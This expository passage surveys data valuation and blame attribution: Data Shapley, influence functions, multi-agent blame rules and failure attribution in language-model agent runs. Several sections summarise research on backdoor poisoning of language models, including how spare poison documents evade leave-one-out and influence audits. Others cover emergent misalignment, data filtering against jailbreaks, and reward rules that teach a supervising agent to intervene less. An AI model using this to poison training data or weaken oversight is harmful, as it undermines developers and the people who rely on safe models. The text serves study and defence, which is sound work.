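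Small groups have a different problem because nobody knows what their outcome should be. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of a company that fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, but Data Shapley requires an outcome for groups that small too. The analyst could fit them with another method or treat them as worthless. By default, one popular software package ignores groups of fewer than five. These choices don't affect the model the company actually uses, so the analyst can't use that model to determine which is right.

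### Equally defensible value functions

Diehl and Wilson use the term "ambiguity set" for a collection of value functions that an analyst could defend equally well. One such set varies the treatment of small groups. Another contains performance measures that rank all models in the same order, such as the mean squared error and its square root. Suppose the mean squared error is 100 with no data, 36 with A, 64 with B and 4 with both. Then A reduces the error by 64, B by 36 and both together by 96, so A and B overlap slightly. After taking square roots, the reductions are 4, 2 and 8, so A and B show synergy instead. The last set varies how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, which for a medical test is often a matter of opinion.

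Using five public datasets, the researchers calculated how far each example's credit could move within each set. On data about financial credit, changing only the treatment of small groups could raise the median person's Data Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by up to fifteen times the average. Across all the datasets and sets, between 2% and 5% of examples could move into or out of the bottom 10% of the ranking, which a developer cleaning the data might delete.

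Data Banzhaf's rankings were much more stable than Data Shapley's when the treatment of small groups changed, because Data Banzhaf gives those groups little weight. For the other two sets, its rankings were about as unstable as Data Shapley's. The treatment of small groups doesn't affect leave-one-out, which uses only the full dataset and subsets with one example missing. Its ranking also stays the same when the analyst takes a square root. Leave-one-out is therefore the most robust to several of these choices, although it fails on duplicates.

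A dishonest valuer can exploit the ambiguity. Once the valuer has trained models on many subsets of the data, trying another value function takes little extra computation. A group's total credit is a weighted sum of the outcomes for all subsets, so the valuer can pick, for each subset size, the treatment that most favours a chosen contributor. The total also changes linearly with the relative penalty for different errors, so the most favourable penalty is at one end of the allowed range. An auditor who saw only the final choices would find each of them reasonable.

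Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ran a similar test with two standard measures of classifier performance, accuracy and the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases that the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The table gives the rank correlation between the credits from the two measures.

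| Dataset | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, examples that rank high under accuracy tend to rank low under F1. Data Banzhaf was steadier on seven of the study's eight datasets, but not on Pol. A steady rule may still value examples wrongly, because it could be steady by being insensitive to what the measures are supposed to capture.

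Tamine, Vono and colleagues suggest checking how much a ranking of training examples depends on the chosen measure before relying on it. They plot each example as a point, with its credits under two basic measures as coordinates. Many common measures correspond approximately to directions on this plot, and each measure ranks the examples by their order along its direction. If turning the direction slightly reorders the points, the ranking mostly reflects the choice of measure. A developer balancing a language model's helpfulness against its harmlessness can use the same check if they may later want a different balance.

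### Scoring whole sources

Ghorbani and Zou also scored whole sources of data. For a model that predicts colon cancer from UK medical records, Nottingham, one of 22 health centres, had a noticeably negative value. The researchers suspect this is because age, the strongest predictor in the full data, didn't differ significantly between Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis.

Scoring just nine sources of training data for a language model can require 511 training runs, one for each non-empty combination of sources. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) reduced this to nine runs in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They used pairs of answers with one marked as better, a kind of data developers use to make models more helpful or safer. They prove that under ideal training, each source changes the relative log-probabilities of two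 answers by a fixed amount, whatever the model learned before. They can therefore add up the changes to reconstruct how a model trained on any combination of sources would score a given set of answers.

They then calculated Shapley values for the nine sources using three reward models, which are models trained to grade answers. The values were broadly consistent across the three models, more so than the accuracy and F1 results would suggest.

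But adding up the changes assumes that sources don't interact during training. They can still interact in the final step, which picks the highest-scoring answer, so a source's Shapley value isn't simply its separate effect. In tests on four models, the reconstruction differed from actually training on the sources in sequence by at most twice the ordinary variation between runs. This supports using the shortcut for these sources, but it is weaker evidence that the shortcut works for two sources that are harmless separately and harmful together, because an average over many prompts could hide a large error on a few.

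### Choosing data to keep

Suppose the behaviour in the example with D, D′ and E is useful, and the developer can train on only two documents. The two with the highest Data Shapley credits are D and D′, which together give 10. D and E would give 14. A random pair gives 12.67 on average, so choosing by Data Shapley is worse here than choosing at random.

Tian and colleagues trace this kind of failure to measures such as accuracy that combine many separate abilities. Two examples can have the same credit whether they help with the same test questions or different ones, and picking the highest scores ignores this difference. Data Shapley can therefore select duplicates, or data from a single class.

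Their method, NASH, calculates credits separately for each test question. It then adds up the chosen examples' credits for each question and passes each total through a curve that flattens as it rises, so further help on the same question counts for less. With a square root as the curve, D and D′ score √10, or about 3.2, while D and E score √5 + √4, or about 4.2, so the method would choose D and E. Because it still starts from Shapley values, it can use existing shortcuts for calculating them.

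Data Shapley does better when much of the data is bad. Tian and colleagues report that *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) found the method selects well from datasets that mix good and low-quality examples. This fits the original experiments, in which Data Shapley found mislabelled examples sooner than leave-one-out. For two of the three models in those experiments, leave-one-out was about as good as inspecting examples at random. A low score can identify a bad example even though the highest-scoring examples don't make a good training set.

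### Influence functions and groups

Retraining a large language model for every example is out of the question. Most work on these models instead uses influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects from a single trained model. The first step estimates how the model's parameters would shift if one of its N training examples were missing:

shift ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × gradient of the example's loss

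The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, which limits how far the parameters move. The second step converts the shift into a change in the outcome:

estimated effect = slope of the outcome × shift

Both steps treat curves as straight lines, so a group's estimate is the sum of its members' estimates. Suppose a model's test error is 9, and removing k of three similar harmful examples changes it to (3 − k)². The slope at k = 0 predicts a drop of 6 for each example, or 18 for all three, but the error can't fall by more than 9. If the three examples are instead helpful, so that removing k of them changes the error to (3 + k)², the sum predicts a rise of 18, but the real rise is 27. Adding up influence scores therefore overstates the benefit of removing similar harmful examples and understates the damage from removing similar helpful ones.

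In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues found that summing the estimated influences of individual training examples often ranks groups of examples surprisingly well by their actual effects, even when the sums are far from the size of those effects. They also showed that this depends on properties of the data and needn't hold in general.

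*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects the plain sum by adding a term for every pair of examples in the group, based on how the outcome curves. This gives exactly 9 and 27 in the example. On six combinations of data and model, the corrected sum predicted the results of retraining much better than the plain sum. The paper also uses the method to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for resembling data already chosen. It beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks, while choosing by ordinary influence did worse than random selection.

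The correction still relies on slopes and curvature at the trained model, so it could miss an effect that appears suddenly when many examples change at once.

### An effect that needs many documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant a hidden fault in a language model. In the main experiment, 250 were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

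The counts suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250. To see how the rules handle one, suppose that the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 250 documents. (The real change is probably more gradual.) The credit of a single malicious document is then:

| Malicious documents in the data | Outcome | Leave-one-out | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 0.0040 | about 10⁻⁷⁵ |
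| 251 | 1 | 0 | 0.0040 | about 10⁻⁷³ |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.036 |

If an attack needs 250 documents and the training data contains exactly 250, every document is necessary, so leave-one-out credits each with the full effect, and the credits add up to 250 times that effect. With one more document, none is necessary, and every credit falls to zero. If an attacker added a few spare documents, leave-one-out would not detect any of them, and neither would influence functions, because the slope is flat beyond the threshold.

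Data Banzhaf gives even stranger results. With exactly 250 documents, a random half almost never contains all of them, so each gets practically no credit. With 500, a random half often contains close to the threshold of 250, and the credits add up to about 18 even though the outcome is only 1. Beta Shapley puts extra weight on small groups, which helps it find mislabelled examples but is a handicap here. With settings of 4 and 1 and exactly 250 documents, it gives each document a credit of about six billionths.

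Only Data Shapley always divides the full effect among the malicious documents. Clean documents get zero, and adding more of them does not change the credits, which matches the finding that the number of malicious documents matters more than their percentage. But an auditor would have to distinguish credits of 0.004 from zero among millions of documents, using estimates from noisy samples. Grouping similar documents and testing the effect of removing each whole group would be more practical.

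### Tracing unsafe behaviour

Many examples can also contribute to a single effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. When developers fine-tune a model on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it often starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics, a behavior called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then scored each example's influence on misaligned answers and retrained the model without some of the examples. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe.

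| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The scores are informative, but removing even the most influential fifth of the data leaves most of the misalignment. Training on only 5% of the data could produce a misalignment rate anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose. A small share of the data is therefore enough to cause the behaviour, which is also why no small share is necessary. Paulo and colleagues warn that low-influence examples aren't harmless, since training on them alone still produces a misaligned model.

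Finding harmful text is a different task from finding influential text. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence worked better. Benchmarks such as *DATE-LM* (2025), which hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, test how well attribution methods find the unsafe examples. A method could do well by recognising unsafe text without measuring how each example affects the model.

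Other researchers have improved results by changing what they measure influence on. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports that tracing unsafe answers directly to training data often fails, and uses a selected subset as the target instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". Measuring influence on a particular answer tends to favour training examples with similar wording, but developers care about the trait.

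Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half benign and half bad examples. On all four, removing the examples with the most influence on the trait worked better than filtering by ordinary influence functions. A simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the direction, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. In these tests, choosing a better target made up for estimating each example's effect much more crudely.

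Scores that take little compute make it practical to filter much larger datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Their score measures how closely an example's gradient matches the gradients of unsafe answers, using only the last four blocks of the network. They first tested it on models with emergent misalignment by comparing insecure code with similar secure code. The insecure example scored higher 60% of the time in a Qwen model, which is not much better than chance, and 87% of the time in a Mistral model.

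They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. For models trained on the rest, the success rate of an automated attack that searches for text to get around a model's refusals fell by up to 22%. The drop was larger than when another language model chose what to remove, and the models largely kept their other abilities. Much of the removed data looked harmless, including failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories.

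The retraining test removed nearly 190,000 examples together, so it doesn't show that each one was a cause. Reddy and colleagues say they use the scores only for ranking and don't try to predict the effect of removing any one example. A developer could use this evidence to justify deleting the whole group, but not to blame the supplier of a particular example.

Influence scores calculated with one model may not suit another. Paulo and colleagues found that different models' scores for the same car advice mostly had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than filtering with the model's own scores. The dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered improved models from three families,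 so the problem may be less serious for some kinds of data. A developer would still be safer recalculating the scores for each new model.

The causes may also predate fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for the origin of the internal features that bad advice amplifies. The models' original training data is secret, so the researchers searched an open text collection instead. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm. If a model learns a character from such stories and the bad advice brings it out, the harmful behaviour is an interaction between two stages of training. The Shapley value would then split credit for the behaviour equally between the two stages, even though a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can change only the advice.

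## Blame and reward among cooperating agents

Giving credit to an agent may change how it behaves, unlike giving credit to an attention head or a training document. An agent here is anything that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a robot, a driver or a language model that uses tools. If it learns from the credit it receives, it will change its behaviour to get more, so a rule that describes a failure well can still be a bad one to train on.

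### Blame as a missed improvement

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare what a team did with the best it could have done. Each agent follows a policy, which determines how it acts in each situation. The team's return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. The amount of blame to divide is

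gap = best joint return − actual return

The value function gives the improvement that each group S of agents could have made while everyone else kept their actual policies:

v(S) = return if S had responded as well as possible − actual return

An agent counts as present if it may correct its policy and absent if it may not. For the whole team, v equals the gap. The paper compares five ways of dividing it:

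- Marginal contribution blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone.
- Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as possible without charging any group more than that group could have improved the return.
- The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value work as before, with each agent's correction as a cause.
- Average participation, the paper's new method, takes every possible group, divides its improvement equally among its pivotal members, and averages the results over all groups. An agent is pivotal if it adds something to at least one group.

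An agent's marginal contribution is the effect of correcting that agent alone, leaving everyone else's faults in place. It is the first-in effect if the analyst counts corrections, and the leave-one-out effect if the analyst counts faults. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same either way.

### Four agents and a threshold

In one of the paper's experiments, four agents move through a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at every step. All four always choose the upper level. The team gains a point at each step if enough agents choose the lower level and loses a point if too few do.

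Suppose first that any group of m or more agents could close the whole gap, and that a smaller group could not improve anything. The table shows the total blame that each method assigns, as a multiple of the gap.

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
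| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Banzhaf, unequal agents | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average participation, unequal agents | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

When one agent is enough, marginal contribution assigns the entire gap to each of the four agents. When two or more are needed, it assigns no blame, because no agent could have helped alone. The Banzhaf value depends on how often an agent's change closes the gap. When two agents are needed (m = 2), this happens if exactly one of the other three has changed, which is true of three of their eight subsets. Each agent therefore gets 3/8 of the gap, and the total is 1.5 times the gap. Under average participation, the total is the fraction of the 15 possible groups that are large enough, which is 15/15, 11/15, 5/15 and 1/15 for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

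The last two rows match the actual experiment, in which the agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the group that changed needed a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10. For m = 2, for example, the only pair with enough weight was the agents with weights 3 and 4. The other three methods give the same totals with or without the weights.

In the weights example, the methods also differ in how much more blame they give to heavier agents. When the group needs a weight of 7, the Shapley value gives the heaviest agent 7/12 of the blame and the lightest 1/12. Average participation gives the heaviest less than twice as much as the lightest, because it divides each group's improvement equally among its members. The lightest agent therefore gets a third of the blame for a group of three, even when the two heaviest would have been enough without it.

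### Improving and getting more blame

A score meant to encourage good work should not increase an agent's blame for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this requirement performance monotonicity. If the other agents' policies stay fixed and one agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher return, its blame must not rise.

They prove that no method can combine this property with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that never make a difference. The proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The table shows the team's reward.

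| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents take action 0, the reward is 0 and the gap is 2. Either agent could have closed the gap alone by taking action 2, so symmetry and efficiency require each to get a blame of 1.

Suppose agent 1 takes action 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9 and the gap shrinks to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer raise the reward, because every action it could take gives 0.9. It must therefore get zero blame, and agent 1 must get all 1.1. Agent 1's blame has gone up from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

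The Shapley value gives these numbers. They are a reasonable description, because after the switch only agent 1 could have closed the remaining gap, but they create a perverse incentive. Marginal contribution lowers agent 1's blame from 2 to 1.1, which is possible only because the blame it assigns to the agents doesn't have to add up to the gap.

Average participation also lowers agent 1's blame here, from 1 to 0.73. But it guarantees this only when the set of pivotal agents stays the same, and in this example agent 2 stops being pivotal. If action 1 had raised the reward to just 0.1, average participation would have increased agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.27.

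The same problem arises in a more realistic setting, a grid on which one agent steers a figure towards a goal and a supervisor can override its moves for a small penalty. The steering agent sometimes ignores squares that carry a penalty. The supervisor decides when to step in using an estimate of the steering agent's reliability, and the team does best when that estimate is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation also assign the supervisor the least blame when its estimate is correct, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values do not.

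The Shapley formula for two agents explains why. Half of the supervisor's blame is for what it could have improved given how the other agent actually steered. The other half is for the loss the supervisor's policy would cause if the other agent steered perfectly, when every intervention would incur a fee for no benefit. The supervisor can reduce this second half by intervening less often than the real steering agent requires, which would be a bad lesson for any system meant to catch another system's mistakes.

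Which property to give up depends on the purpose. If the agents' owners have to pay for the damage, the shares should sum to the bill, so the rule has to keep efficiency. If the purpose is to improve the agents, the sum hardly matters, and performance monotonicity matters more. However, marginal contribution can fail as an incentive. In the threshold task, it gives every agent zero blame whenever two or more have to change, so none of them has a reason to start.

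### Unknown policies and broken rules

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from records of what they did. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that investigators who rely on a best guess typically blame some agents too much, and that the excess grows with the uncertainty. Their alternative follows the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They consider every policy consistent with the evidence and look for the least blame each agent could deserve.

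This protects innocent agents but leaves more of the gap unexplained. The blame assigned by marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality fell to zero even when the uncertainty was small. Average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. According to the paper, too little blame also weakens the incentive to improve.

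The value function limits all five methods to measuring what would have changed the outcome, so they ignore whether anyone broke a rule. In the paper's example, one driver runs a stop sign and could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other drives below the speed limit but would probably have got through safely by speeding. The model assigns more blame to the second driver, who obeyed the law.

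### Credit as a training reward

When agents learn from the credit they receive, the simplest approach is to give every agent the team's score. But then an agent that contributed nothing gets the same reward as one that did all the work.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use removal instead. They train two language models to solve mathematics problems together: a Thinker that writes out some reasoning, and a Solver that reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's reward starts from

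team's score − score when the Solver works alone

The Thinker's reward is its leave-one-out effect, which is the team's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. If the Solver would have got the answer right anyway, the Thinker gets zero. The Solver can't be rewarded this way because without it there is no answer to score, so its reward combines the team's score with its score when working alone.

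The Solver's score when working alone doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the Thinker can raise its reward only by raising the team's score. Similarly, marginal contribution has performance monotonicity because the best an agent could have achieved doesn't depend on what it actually did.

But this also limits the benefit of removing the Solver's score. Li and colleagues prove that, under this independence, subtracting the score leaves the average direction of the Thinker's training the same as with the shared reward. Any advantage has to come from less noise or from the further adjustments they make to the rewards before training.

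The results are consistent with a modest advantage for the removal reward. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four models in the main comparison scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the removal reward than with the shared reward. On AMC23, a smaller test, three of the models scored 10 to 15 points higher with the removal reward, and the fourth scored 12.5 points lower. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with the removal reward than with the shared reward. The removal reward also used more computation, and the comparisons did not adjust for the difference.

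Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values as the rewards. Their example is a team with a planner, a database agent and an analyst. To find out what a smaller team would have achieved, they would replay the conversation up to the missing agent's first message and let the remaining agents continue. A judge model would then divide each agent's credit among its messages. A failed run scores zero, which leaves little credit to divide, so they would look for the first mistake instead, much as benchmarks of failed language-model runs do. They have not tested the proposal.

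They argue that Shapley rewards encourage cooperation, partly because an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost nothing. But if either of two agents could earn the full score alone, their formula gives each agent half of it, just as two copies of a training document each got half the credit. The removal rule would give both agents zero.

The Shapley value has a deeper problem as a reward. Its table includes teams with missing members, and an agent can raise its average by doing well in them, even though those teams never form in practice. Suppose an agent can either specialise or become an all-rounder, and its teammate achieves nothing alone.

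| Agent's choice | Score alone | Team's score | Shapley reward | Removal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| All-rounder | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

The team does better with a specialist, but the Shapley reward is higher for the all-rounder. The removal rewards can add up to more than the team's score. That would be a serious fault in dividing profits, but it does no harm in training, where the rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total.

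### A softmax split in practice

Researchers also divide credit within a single agent's run. The agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, and each action consists of several tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduces FACTOR, a method that assigns credit to actions and tokens separately.

To assign credit to each action, a small network estimates the chance of success before and after it, and the action's credit is the change. These changes sum to the credit for the whole run. This resembles the Shapley procedure, but uses a single order of arrival instead of averaging over all of them. The order of an agent's actions is known from the record, unlike the order in which the two pumps that shared a pipe started.

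For tokens, the method uses a softmax. Each token's score is the change in its log-probability once the model has seen the result of the action, with the sign reversed for harmful actions and the size capped at 3. If an action has L tokens, the share of token j is

(1 − η)/L + η × e^(score of j/τ) / sum of e^(score/τ) over the action's tokens

The setting η controls how much of the credit goes through the softmax, and the rest is divided equally. The softmax is active only from step 11 to step 49 of 150, and η falls from about 0.55 to nearly zero over that period.

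This is a narrower use of softmax than dividing an interaction between two causes. The method divides each action's whole credit, including anything the tokens might have done separately, and the scores are not separate effects. It does avoid the problem with units, since a change in log-probability is the same whether an analyst records success as a fraction or a percentage. The cap also limits the ratio between any two tokens' shares to at most e⁶, or about 400, at temperature 1 and 3.3 at temperature 5.

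Ma and colleagues tested six temperatures on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), all simulated in text. The table shows success rates in percent, from one training run per setting and environment.

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Equal shares, no softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.1 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
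| WebShop | 81.5 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 47.6 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 47.1 |

A temperature of 1 did best in all three environments, but anything from 0.5 to 2 came within half a point. Repeated runs at the default setting varied by about as much, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the exact temperature in that range probably doesn't matter. At 0.1, nearly all of the softmax credit goes to a single token, and the result on ALFWorld was worse than with equal shares.

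The division of credit among actions mattered more than the division among tokens within an action. Over three runs, giving every action the same credit lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Giving every token in an action the same credit lowered scores by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld, and made almost no difference on ALFWorld. Shuffling the token shares at random did worse than equal shares on all three benchmarks, so concentrating credit helps only if it goes to the right tokens.

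The choice of unit also affects credit here. Many training methods average over tokens, so an action with six tokens counts twice as much as one with three, even if both deserve the same credit. FACTOR averages within each action first. This change alone improved the older method that FACTOR builds on by 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as the softmax did.

### Effects through other agents

One agent's action often affects the outcome by changing what the other agents do later. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) try to separate this effect from the action's other effects. In their simulated example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation,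 the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

To find how much of this effect passes through the agents, the researchers keep the original treatment at step 10 but let both agents act afterwards as they would have if the treatment had changed. This raises the chance of success by 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. They assign the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, to changes in the patient's condition.

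The order of measurement affects this result. The researchers measure the agents' part first and assign the rest, including any interaction between the two, to the patient's condition. They point out that the two parts need not sum to the total when each is measured separately. If the interaction were larger than 0.072, splitting it equally would put the agents ahead, so the narrow lead of the patient's condition may come from that order.

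The method then divides the agents' part between the clinician and the AI by Shapley value, and the patient's part among the time steps in proportion to how much each step reduces uncertainty about the effect.

### Blame when outcomes depend on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley blame to agents whose actions can fail. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The value function gives the probability of a crash when a given set of cars act as they did and the others do their best to prevent it.

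| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.60 |
| Car 2 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The cars could not have avoided the first 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The separate effects are 0.48 and 0.08, and the interaction is 0.32. The Shapley value gives car 1 a blame of 0.64 and car 2 a blame of 0.24, while the proportional split would give about 0.75 and 0.13. The leave-one-out effects are 0.8 and 0.4.

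Both cars made the same choice, and car 1 gets more blame because its brakes were more likely to work. Mu and Najib intend this, since they want responsibility to reflect what an agent was able to do. But if car 1 had no working brakes, its blame would drop to zero and car 2 would get all of it. The table covers the decision to brake but not the decision to drive a car that can't stop. Mu and Najib also study agents that weigh their own reward against the blame they expect. If such agents could choose their equipment, this value function would give them a reason to choose bad brakes.

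### A million agents

Calculating Shapley values for large populations takes too long. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses the Aumann–Shapley value, calculated by applying integrated gradients to agents with a baseline of zero. For 1 million agents, this took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 15 minutes for an estimate of ordinary Shapley values. The two values can differ when agents interact.

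The researchers applied it to 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over two weeks in April 2026. Their main indicator measures how much attention a topic gets:

heat = log(1 + average reach × average activity × average response)

Reach is the logarithm of one plus the user's follower count. Activity and response are calculated the same way, from the number of posts the user made on the topic and the number of replies they received, respectively. For a technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers got 24% of the credit. In a sample of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, the same follower groups got 48%. Small simulations often use prominent accounts, so they could easily overstate how much those accounts matter.

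The paper proves that a single correction factor can always reconcile a small sample with the full population if the indicator is an average over users, but that this is not guaranteed for other indicators. This explains less of the difference than it might seem to. Even for a simple average, the biased sample raised the top 1%'s share by about 20 points, mainly because it contained more prominent users. A random sample of 100 did not inflate the share this way, and usually understated it slightly.

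The division of credit also depends on the indicator. In the full population, the top 1% got 3.7% of the credit for heat on the technology topic but 9.7% for the variance between users. In the biased sample, the shares were 11.3% and 78.3%.

Integrating the formula for heat gives each user the average of their shares of the total reach, the total activity and the total response. A third of the credit therefore depends only on followers, and users get some of it even if they never posted about the topic. The paper acknowledges this and says that its scores don't show what would have happened without a user. A platform deciding whom to moderate would need a value function that measures what happens when accounts are removed.

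## Finding the agent at fault in failed language-model runs

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers usually have a log of what each agent wrote and did. Failure attribution means working out from that log which agent caused the failure, and at which step. Reading one long log can take an expert half an hour, so researchers are trying to have another language model, called a judge, do the attribution. To test a judge, they need failed runs with known answers, and most benchmarks accept only one agent and one step as the answer for each run. If several agents made mistakes, someone has to choose which one to count, and two well-known benchmarks use rules that can lead to different choices.

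### The earliest decisive error

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with logs of 5 to 130 entries. Experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition of a decisive error. Step t of a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when everything before t is kept the same, the action at t is replaced with a correct one, and the system continues from there. When several steps pass this test, the earliest one is assigned all the blame.

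A fault is therefore decisive if its leave-one-out effect is the whole failure. Two faults can both pass this test, and their effects then add up to two failures when only one occurred. Choosing the earliest fault brings the total back to one, but the test provides no basis for choosing it over the later one.

The experts applied the definition by reading logs, so they had to imagine how a corrected run would have gone. They were uncertain about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion and voting.

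The task was harder for judges. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook for developers, the best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. This may be partly because the benchmark's prompts don't match its definition. With one prompt, the judge sees the whole log and must name the agent directly responsible and the step of its first mistake. It must pick a single agent even if none made an obvious mistake. With another, the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first action with an error that could hinder the task. With a third, the judge keeps halving the log to find the most critical mistake. These mistakes can be at different steps in the same run, and none of them has to be the earliest decisive one.

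### The last missed recovery

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from 380 runs of three agent systems. Its labels attribute each failure to the step at which it became inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching an early mistake and misses it, the later agent is at fault.

Formally, failure is inevitable at a step if every feasible continuation from there fails. Taken literally, this would make failure inevitable only at the final answer, because language models vary their answers and some later agent could nearly always notice a false statement and correct it by luck. In practice, deciding when failure became inevitable has to rest on the agents' assigned roles, and so on who had a duty to check. The methods for dividing blame among cooperating agents did not account for such duties when they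 assigned blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

Three annotators labelled the runs. Before they discussed the doubtful ones, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4o, matched the final labels when it was given the correct answer to the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

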